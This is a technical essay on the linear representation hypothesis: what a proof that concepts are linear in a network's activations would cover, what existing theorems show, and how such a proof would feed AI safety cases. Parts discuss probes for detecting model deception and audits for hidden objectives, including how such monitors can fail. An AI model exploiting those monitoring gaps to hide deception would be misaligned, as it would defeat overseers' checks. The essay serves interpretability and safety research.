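# What a proof of faithful linear semantics in a network's activations would support in AI safety arguments

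## What would the proof say, and which safety claims would use it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. Researchers treat each list of $d$ numbers as a vector in a space of $d$ dimensions, which lets them measure the distances and angles between these vectors.

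Training adjusts a network until its predictions are good, but no engineer decides what its activations mean, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One of their older clues comes from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so a change in the word's gender appears as movement in one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks generally store the properties of their inputs in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis and use it to build or justify a tool.

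Some of these tools are for safety: detectors for deception, methods for making a model behave better, and audits for hidden goals. Suppose someone proved the assumption for one trained network, over its training text. We will call this theorem the guarantee. Whether it would help any of these tools depends on exactly what it covers, which the phrase "concepts are linear" leaves mostly unspecified.

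### Directions, probes and steering vectors

A concept here is a property of an input that has a definite value, such as whether a sentence is in French. A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept varies.

A toy network has two activations per sentence and represents two concepts, French and formal. Being French adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations and being formal adds $(1, 1)$. A casual English sentence then has activations $(0, 0)$, a casual French one $(1, 0)$, a formal English one $(1, 1)$ and a formal French one $(2, 1)$.

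A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a concept. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The score is $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector, and a score above zero means the concept is present. For French, let the weights be $(1, -1)$ and the constant $-0.5$. The formal French sentence scores $1 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the probe classifies it as French. The formal English sentence scores $1 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.5$, so the probe classifies it as not French. Casual sentences get the same two scores, because the weights $(1, -1)$ are at right angles to the formal direction $(1, 1)$ and formality cancels out. The arrangement comes from an example with "cat" and "happy" in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). In a real network nobody knows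 the right weights beforehand, so the researcher fits them to examples with known labels.

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations midway through the computation to change the model's behaviour. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the formal English sentence at $(1, 1)$ gives $(2, 1)$, the position of the formal French sentence, and the later layers continue from there. The steering vector $(1, 0)$ is different from the probe's weights $(1, -1)$, although both concern French. The best-known real case is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

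### All features, or some

Interpretability researchers often say "feature" where this discussion says "concept", and the usual slogan is that networks represent features as directions. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two readings of this slogan. The weak reading is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong reading is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding more linear features adds little support for the strong form, since the features researchers manage to find may be unrepresentative.

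Taken literally, the strong form already has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list several: some transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, and the GRU, an older kind of network, stores the position of a token in concentric layers. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a plane is as linear as a line, so if the hypothesis were worded to allow features of two or more dimensions, the days of the week would no longer refute it.

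The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. A proof of the weak form would also be of little use to anyone with a safety tool, because it would show that a network represents some concepts linearly but not whether deception is one of them.

### A claim precise enough to prove

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking about features in general. On their definition, a claim of linearity is always about one model, one place in it (usually a layer), one feature and one distribution of inputs. The network represents the feature linearly if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ such that

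$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the input $x$, $y(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $\ell$ is a loss that measures how wrong an answer is, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the inputs come from. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For a yes-or-no feature, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.02 means that some linear probe is right on at least 98% of inputs.

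All four items need to be fixed because the results can change a great deal when one of them changes. OthelloGPT is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the same boards were described in terms of "my" stones and "your" stones, probes on the same network reached 99% in a middle layer. The data matter as much. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early test of analogies like king and queen, but under 30% on a larger one. The layer matters too. In a study of features such as sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, probes and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model.

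The second half of the definition rests on the distinction between forming a representation and using it. Formation is the step from input to activations, and it succeeds if a linear probe can recover the feature from $h(x)$. Use is the step from activations to output, and it requires the rest of the network to do something with the feature. A probe tests only formation, because it can find information that is in the activations as a by-product of something else, whether or not that information influences the next token. To show use, a researcher has to change the activations in a specified way and check that the output changes as it would have if the feature itself had been different. In the toy network, this would mean moving the activations for the formal English sentence to $(2, 1)$ and checking whether the model continues in French. Lee and colleagues set a tolerance for formation but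 not for use, and a theorem would need one for each.

### The guarantee in four clauses

A safety argument needs more than a definition of linearity for one feature at a time, which a survey can use, because it will typically concern several concepts, their relations and sometimes everything in the network. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a named class of concepts and $c(x)$ the value of the concept $c$ on the input $x$. We fix one layer and the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The guarantee then has four clauses, which a mathematician could prove separately.

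The read-out clause takes over the formation half of the survey's definition and extends it to the whole class. For every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ there are weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c,\; c(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

In plain words, each concept on the list has a linear probe whose average error is small.

The geometry clause concerns how concepts lie relative to one another. Its starting point is the counterfactual pair, two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ that differ in one concept and nothing else. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, built their formal version of the hypothesis on such pairs and connected it to both probing and steering. For every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ there is a vector $v_c$ such that, for all pairs that differ only in $c$,

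$$h(x_1) - h(x_0) = \alpha\, v_c \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \langle v_c, v_{c'} \rangle = 0 \ \text{ if } c \text{ and } c' \text{ are causally separable.}$$

The left-hand part follows a definition by Jiang and colleagues in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), under which switching the concept on always moves the activations in the same direction, though perhaps by a different distance each time. The right-hand part concerns causally separable concepts, which should lie roughly at right angles under an appropriate inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles). *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines two concepts as causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other.

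Much depends on the word "appropriate" there. In the toy network, French $(1, 0)$ and formal $(1, 1)$ meet at 45 degrees. If we rewrite every activation $(p, q)$ as $(p - q,\, q)$, French stays at $(1, 0)$ and formal moves to $(0, 1)$, so the two are at right angles. If we also change the French probe's weights from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$, every score stays the same. Angles can therefore change while all the probes keep working, which is why Yao and colleagues insist that a claim about angles must state which changes of coordinates it treats as mere redescription. A right angle is also weak evidence by itself, because two vectors picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A proof of the geometry clause would therefore have to name its inner product and derive the angles from relations in the data.

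The use clause is about what happens downstream. Write $P(c \mid h)$ for the probability that the model's output has the concept $c$ when the later layers carry on from the activations $h$. For every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$, every step $\alpha$ up to some stated size, and every concept $z$ that is causally separable from $c$,

$$P(c \mid h + \alpha v_c) > P(c \mid h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(z \mid h + \alpha v_c) = P(z \mid h) .$$

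A push along the French direction makes the output more French without changing its formality. The equation on the right is the causal selectivity condition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates from Park and colleagues. The inequality on the left is only a minimum requirement. A steering vector that raises the chance of an honest answer from 50% to 50.1% satisfies the formula but is too weak to be useful, so a useful theorem would also specify how far the output moves for a step of a given length.

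That leaves the completeness clause, which corresponds to the strong form of the hypothesis:

$$h(x) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} c(x)\, v_c .$$

The activations are a sum of contributions from the concepts in the class, with no remainder that could encode anything else. Garg and colleagues define linear representation by this equation, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) states the hypothesis in much the same way.

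If the class $\mathcal{C}$ is unrestricted, the equation is trivially true, because any list of 4,000 numbers is a sum of 4,000 "concepts" such as "the value of number 17". The clause has content only when $\mathcal{C}$ consists of concepts that a person can understand, which Smith treats as a further assumption, separate from linearity. That assumption is demanding. Zhang and McCoy consider a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. A plain sum of the concepts "2", "1" and "7" is the same for 2, 7, 1, so it loses the order that the network needs. A separate concept for each number in each position ("7 in third position") would restore the order, but they judge that natural language would need a hopelessly large set of concepts, one for every word in every grammatical slot. They prefer to multiply each item by a vector for its role before adding.

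Completeness also doesn't imply the other clauses. If the toy network represents three concepts, at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the activation $(1, 1)$ could mean that the third concept is present alone or that the other two are present together. Every activation is still an exact sum of concepts, but no probe, linear or otherwise, can distinguish these two cases. For this reason, Garg and colleagues treat linear representation and linear accessibility as separate properties.

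### What the quantifiers leave open

The theorem covers only concepts in the class $\mathcal{C}$, which comes first in the formulas. Listing the right word in $\mathcal{C}$ is not enough, because the same word can refer to different concepts. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender" in language models, one of which used the difference between words like "king" and "queen" as the feature, while the other used bias in sentences about nurses. A proof for the first feature would not transfer to the second. "Deception" is likely to leave at least as much room for confusion.

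A theorem would also apply to a specific layer and wouldn't establish anything about the next. This is already a problem in practice because the existing theorems are about the last layer, while the tools mostly work on middle layers.

Then there is the average. The read-out clause bounds the mean error over the training distribution, and for a rare concept a small mean error is easy to come by. Suppose that a concept is present in one input out of 10,000. A "probe" that always answers "absent" has an average error of 0.0001, comfortably inside a tolerance of 0.001, and it never detects anything. Garg and colleagues use a stricter condition,

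$$|\,w_c \cdot h(x) - c(x)\,| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in S ,$$

which bounds the error on each single input in a set $S$. With a small $\varepsilon$ it rules out the useless probe, provided that $S$ contains at least one input where the concept is present. For a safety argument this worst-case version is clearly the better one to have. It is also much harder to prove, and somebody has to say what $S$ is.

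Finally, the clauses are claims that weights and vectors exist, and a proof could establish this without finding any of them. A researcher would still have to find the deception probe by training it on correctly labeled examples of deception.

### Where a safety argument would use it

Developers and regulators might use a theorem about activations in a safety case, but they do not act on such theorems alone. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have their own versions. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into a precise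 claim, evidence, and an argument that links the two. It adds that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also treats safety cases as something to build towards, though it wants structured safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

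The guarantee would count as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has categories for mechanistic evidence and formal methods, and a proof about a network's internals would fit either. Safety cases tend to go wrong in the argument that links evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Concluding that a monitor works because the representations are provably linear would leave the same gap.

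The proof could most naturally support three safety claims. One is that a probe on the model's activations detects deception. This claim appears to require little beyond the read-out clause, as long as deception is in the class $\mathcal{C}$.

A developer might also claim that a steering vector controls some behaviour, for example that adding it keeps the model from flattering its users. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, bases the theory behind them on the linear representation hypothesis. The developer's claim relies on the use clause, because a vector that the later layers ignore cannot change the model's behaviour. It also relies on the geometry clause, because the developer adds the same vector on every input, which assumes that the concept has the same direction each time.

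The remaining claim is that an audit of the model has found no hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues but does not disclose, and that its developers did not intend. The evidence has to show that no such goal exists. Several researchers have proposed checking whether every feature in a network is safe, but Smith doubts that this is a good strategy if the strong form of the hypothesis is false. An auditor needs the read-out clause to check each concept in $\mathcal{C}$, and the completeness clause to know that there is nothing else to check. The audit therefore needs a theorem about all the concepts, whereas the claims about probes and steering vectors could in principle use a theorem about a single concept.

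## What has been proved so far?

Researchers have proved several theorems about linear structure in networks, but none of those discussed here establishes the guarantee. Some are about word vectors, which are far simpler than a language model, and others are only about a language model's last layer. Each theorem comes close to proving a different clause of the guarantee, and its assumptions give some idea of what a full proof would need.

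### Word vectors and the circle of months

The most complete results concern word embeddings, the vectors that methods such as word2vec learn, one for each word in the vocabulary. These methods learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same short stretch of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

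$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

The entry is $-2$ when two words never appear together, 0 when they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they appear together three times as often as that.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix merely multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that methods like word2vec learn the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. Coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

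$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_\mu|} ,$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the $i$-th entry of eigenvector $\mu$ and $\Lambda_\mu$ is its eigenvalue. Anyone with the co-occurrence counts can therefore calculate the word vectors without training anything.

For the months of the year, the calculation needs only pen and paper. How often two months appear together depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and March co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as June and August. This is translation symmetry, and it means that $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$ for some function $C$, with months counted around the year and $C(m) = C(-m)$. Now multiply this 12-by-12 matrix by the vector whose $j$-th entry is $\cos(2\pi j/12)$. With $m = i - j$,

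$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi (i-m)}{12} = \Big[\sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12} .$$

The last step expands the cosine of a difference, and the sine terms cancel because $C$ is symmetric. Multiplying the cosine vector by $C$ therefore only scales it by the number in square brackets, so it is an eigenvector. The same calculation shows that the sine vector is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Month $i$ therefore has two coordinates proportional to $\cos(2\pi i/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi i/12)$, which place the months around a circle like the hours on a clock face.

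Waves that go around two or more times a year are eigenvectors too. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. In that case, for many evenly spaced words, the wave that goes around $n$ times has amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls off. For $\sigma = 1$ the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first and the third about a third. The circle dominates, and the faster waves appear as ripples on it.

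The same theory gives a version of the read-out clause with an explicit error. A linear probe can combine the waves to recover a coordinate, such as a year or a latitude. The squared error of a probe that uses the $r$ leading components shrinks like $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

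Karkada and colleagues also checked how much the circle depends on direct evidence about months. Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they took the co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, deleted the entries for pairs of months, and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot leaves out "May"), and their inner products closely matched the deleted entries. The information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of such words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so a change to 144 entries cannot disturb them much.

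Korchinski and colleagues (2025) had explained analogies in a similar way, by assuming that weakly correlated yes-or-no attributes drive co-occurrence. A stripped-down version with four words shows how this works. Give "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" a value $s_i = \pm 1$ for royal or not and $t_i = \pm 1$ for female or not, and suppose that sharing an attribute makes two words appear together more often:

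$$M_{ij} = a\, s_i s_j + b\, t_i t_j .$$

The list of $s$ values and the list of $t$ values are then eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $4a$ and $4b$, and the vector for word $i$ is $(\sqrt{a}\,s_i,\ \sqrt{b}\,t_i)$. "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both equal $(0, 2\sqrt{b})$. The royal direction is at right angles to the female direction because the two attributes are independent in the data. Chiang and colleagues (2020) found experimentally that analogies survived the removal of every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as king and queen.

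This proves the geometry clause from the statistics of the data, as the clause requires, but only for word embeddings, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Karkada and colleagues measured a good match between their predicted shapes and the internals of large language models, but they did not prove that the match must hold. The theory also leaves out some of what a language model does. For example, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer.

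Relations in the data can also produce weaker structure than a shared direction. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", with temperatures in Celsius inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. It computed the steps from colder to warmer items in each set. The similarities between steps followed a similar pattern in both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.62, against about 0.31 for shuffled labels. But matching steps in the two sets had an average cosine of only 0.07, close to a right angle. Even among the Celsius steps, the average cosine was 0.24. This model therefore seems to have no single direction for "warmer", and the geometry clause would fail for it if "warmer" were in the class $\mathcal{C}$.

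### The softmax and the last layer

Theorems about language models usually begin with the final step of the computation, which turns activations into probabilities. Let $f(x)$ be the last-layer activations for the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be a vector that the model stores for each token $y$. The softmax function sets

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

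Dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big) .$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of the activations, so the last layer has a built-in linear probe for any concept that amounts to a choice between two next tokens, such as "queen" over "king". Something like the use clause also holds, since adding $\alpha v$ to $f(x)$ changes the log-odds by exactly $\alpha\, v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$. But few concepts that matter for safety amount to a choice between two next tokens. Misleading a user, for example, can involve almost any word.

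Jiang and colleagues proved a result about concepts in general, using a model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts generate the text. The left-hand part of the geometry clause comes from their paper. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log P(y\mid x)$ for the token that actually came next. They showed that this objective and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, together favour linear structure in the activations. In the limit of long training, the direction of a concept becomes the same in every context. Their assumptions include that the text determines the hidden concepts, which makes the problem much simpler than it is for real text.

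Perfect alignment is rare in practice, as Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) point out in *How are linear representations learned?* They trained an image network in which it levelled off well below the maximum. To find out what sets the level, they solved the training process exactly for a small linear network, one without the non-linear steps between layers. Its inputs are objects with a shape and a colour. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones, so that the geometry clause requires $\alpha = 1$. Let $\nu_x$ measure how much the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how much they depend on shape alone, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the training targets. Training ends at

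$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

$\alpha_\infty$ equals 1 only if one of the two ratios is zero. If both are 0.25, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.6, and the two shape directions are 53 degrees apart. Under the approximation that Yang and colleagues use, if a shape probe trained on red objects has an error rate of 2.3% on blue ones at $\alpha = 1$, its error rate rises to 11.5% at $\alpha = 0.6$, with everything else equal.

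Their theory also covers hidden layers, but only in linear networks of any depth and in non-linear networks of infinite width. They proved that non-linear steps weaken the alignment, and found signs of this weakening in Gemma 4, a recent language model.

Lee and colleagues object to how other researchers use the softmax theorems. Jiang and colleagues and Park and colleagues both define $f(x)$ as the last layer, so their proofs do not justify claims about earlier layers. Yet the clearest linearity in experiments appears in those earlier layers. Probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through the network.

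The gap is hard to close with the same argument, because the softmax constrains only the activations that it multiplies directly, and there are nonlinear layers between a middle layer and the output. If a network distorted its middle-layer activations in some complicated but reversible way, the later layers could undo the distortion and produce the same output.

### All models or none

Even at the last layer, the output does not fully determine the activations. Doubling every activation $f(x)$ and halving every token vector $g(y)$ leaves each product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix $A$ can be applied to the activations, and its inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$ to the token vectors, without changing the products. An identifiability theorem shows that models with the same output probabilities must have the same representations, up to a stated transformation.

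Roeder and colleagues (2021) proved the basic theorem. If two models with the same $d$ have identical output probabilities, and a diversity condition holds, then $f(x) = A\tilde f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$, where $f(x)$ and $\tilde f(x)$ are the first and second models' activations. The condition is that the activations $f(x)$ for all possible texts together span all $d$ dimensions of the space, and that the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ between the token vectors and that of one fixed token do too. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet. As when we rewrote the toy network's coordinates, probes carry over (the weights $w$ become $A^\top w$), but angles may change.

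The condition fails if, for example, a model has three activations in its last layer and every token vector has 0 as its third number. The third activation is always multiplied by 0, so the network could store a constant, noise or an elaborate function of the input there without changing any output probability. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to such cases. Two models have the same output distribution exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the output are linear transformations of each other. The representations may have different numbers of dimensions, and the parts that never affect the output are unconstrained.

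Marconato and colleagues define a concept by a question about a text $s$, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model has the linear probing property for this question if a linear probe on $f(s)$, the activations before the question arrives, reproduces the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model gives after reading the question. If the property lies within the parts of the activations that affect the output, either all models with the same output distribution have it or none do. Directions that are parallel in one of these models need to be parallel in the others only within those parts.

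This theorem about the read-out clause is conditional. It doesn't show that any model has the linear property, and Marconato and colleagues leave why such properties emerge to future work. The concept is also slightly different, because the clause compares the probe with the true value $c(x)$, while the theorem compares it with the model's own answer. If a model wrongly answers "no" to "Is this statement a lie?", a perfect probe of this kind gives the same wrong answer.

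The unconstrained parts are a problem for the completeness clause because their contents can't be inferred from output probabilities. This is harmless in the last layer, where the unconstrained parts have no effect on the next token. It may matter in a middle layer, because a transformer attends to earlier positions when it generates later tokens, so activations that are irrelevant to the current token can still influence later ones.

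Real models' activations may be less distorted than the theorem allows. Many researchers have plotted activations along the few directions in which they vary most and seen parallel lines. Large distortions in the parts the theorem leaves unconstrained would have hidden these lines. Marconato and colleagues infer that something outside their theorem, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, keeps these distortions small.

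A bigger difficulty is the premise that two models have *exactly* the same output distribution. The premise would hold if both had learned the true distribution of text, but a model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to express that distribution. The softmax also gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, including the many that never occur in real text. So no trained model predicts text perfectly, and two trained models need not agree exactly.

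### Almost the same predictions

One would hope that models with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this can fail badly. They measure the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p') = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}\Big] ,$$

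which is zero when the predictions are identical. It is the natural measure here, because minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. However small a KL divergence one asks for, there are two models that are at least that close and whose last-layer activations are not linear transformations of each other.

The proof constructs such a pair. In a two-dimensional example, the first model sorts images into classes. The class vectors $g(y)$ all have length $\rho$ and point in different directions, so they lie on a circle. Each image's activation vector points closest to the vector for the correct class, so images of cats form a cluster near the "cat" vector. The proof makes the second model by shuffling the class vectors around the circle and moving each cluster along with its class. Each activation vector keeps its length and its angle to the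 correct class vector, but "cat" may now be next to "ship" instead of "dog".

Both models choose the correct class and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability. For a picture of a cat, the first gives some of it to "dog", and the second gives it to "ship". This disagreement vanishes as $\rho$ grows, because the probability left for the wrong classes vanishes. Suppose an image has activations of length 1 that point straight at its class vector, and the nearest rival class vector is 60 degrees away. The correct class is then $e^{\rho/2}$ times as probable as the rival, which is about 4.5 times for $\rho = 3$ and about 8,100 times for $\rho = 18$. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at $\rho = 3$ to 0.0001 at $\rho = 18$. The linear similarity of the models' activations stayed at about 0.001, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

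The shuffle can remove a linear probe. Suppose the car, truck, ship and aeroplane clusters are next to each other in the first model. A straight line then separates vehicles from animals, so "vehicle" has a linear probe. If the shuffle places animals between the vehicles, no straight line can separate the two groups. The read-out clause for "vehicle" then becomes false, even though the predictions have hardly changed.

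Nielsen and colleagues also saw shuffled clusters in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with only two dimensions in the last layer. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because the networks differed in their detailed predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, and because two dimensions is unusually few for ten classes.

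Closeness does suffice under a stricter measure. KL divergence gives each token a weight equal to its probability, so it scarcely matters whether a model considers a token a million-to-one or a billion-to-one shot. The log-likelihood variance distance of Nielsen and colleagues does count such differences. One of its main terms is the largest value, over tokens $y$, of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\Big[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\Big]} ,$$

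where $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log-odds of $y$ against a fixed reference token. If the distance between two models is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, is at most $2M\epsilon$, with $M$ the number of dimensions. The theorem needs a stronger form of the diversity condition.

The bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. With two dimensions that threshold is 0.25, and the distance between the CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00012. Experiments on artificial data offer some encouragement, because wider networks ended up closer by this distance and had more similar representations. But developers train models on cross-entropy, which does not directly reward this kind of closeness.

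If someone proved the guarantee's read-out clause for one network, a second network with the same architecture, data and loss would still need its own proof. These results also cover only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### When each context has one continuation

The shuffling argument also works on training data in which each input has a single correct label. Two models can then both reach arbitrarily low loss and still have unrelated representations. Text is close to this situation because, although a short phrase such as "San Francisco is famous for its" appears many times with different continuations, a context of several hundred words almost never appears twice. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, note that this lack of repetition conflicts with the usual explanation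 of meaning in activations, which is that two contexts have similar representations because the same words follow them.

Existing theory predicts that a network trained for long enough on data with one label per input will map all inputs with the same label to one point, and that the points for different labels will be equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language with two colours and four shapes, where each combination had its own label. Early in training (epoch 30 in one example), activations for inputs that shared a colour or a shape were closer together. After 10,000 epochs, the largest network had moved towards the equidistant arrangement, in which a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star.

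Both arrangements satisfy the read-out clause, but only one satisfies the geometry clause. In the fully collapsed state, a linear probe for "red" works perfectly, with the sum of the four red points as its weights. But the step from blue circle to red circle is at right angles to the step from blue square to red square, so "red" no longer has one direction. A developer who tested only the probe would not notice that no single steering vector for "red" works for every shape.

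It is unclear how far this collapse occurs in a large language model, since it needs ample capacity and very long training. Zhao and colleagues also found that the collapse is generally strongest near the output, and that the semantic arrangement can remain visible in earlier and middle layers. That would fit the observation that linearity is often clearest in the middle of a network, though their evidence comes from toy languages.

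### Hidden concepts, belief states and frequency

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, come closer to the idea of a network that represents concepts behind the text. In their model, hidden concepts with discrete values generate both the context and the next token. They do not require that text reveals all the concepts, and the concepts may influence each other in any way. Under the diversity condition and two further conditions, which limit how strongly a single token can shift the probabilities of the concepts, the last layer satisfies

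$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b .$$

Here $c_i$ runs over all combinations of concept values, and $p(c = c_i\mid x)$ is the probability of a combination given the text $x$. In words, the activations are a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to these combinations.

This is the nearest thing to a general theorem on the origin of linear concepts, and Liu and colleagues use it to explain both probes and steering vectors, but it has limits for a safety argument. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and the matrix $A$ compresses these into a few thousand activations, so the equation alone does not ensure that a probe can recover each concept. The approximation also becomes exact only in the limit where the context and next token together leave no doubt about the concepts. A lie differs from a mistake in the speaker's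 intent, which Liu and colleagues note may not show in a sentence.

In related experiments, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an internal state that is not included in the training data. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each possible state and update it after every token. A linear map from the activations recovered these probabilities, even where they formed a fractal. In one case the map needed activations from several layers, because states that predicted the same next token had merged in the last layer. This is evidence for the read-out clause in middle layers, but it comes from measurements on small networks whose data-generating process was fully known.

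A language model's data is much less even, and frequency seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025, described in the survey by Lee and colleagues) studied relations between pairs of words in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations for relations whose words often appear together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive. This agrees with the word-vector theory, in which frequent and widely shared patterns produce the large eigenvalues. It also means a class $\mathcal{C}$ of common concepts is a poor guide to rare ones, for which a good linear probe may not exist.

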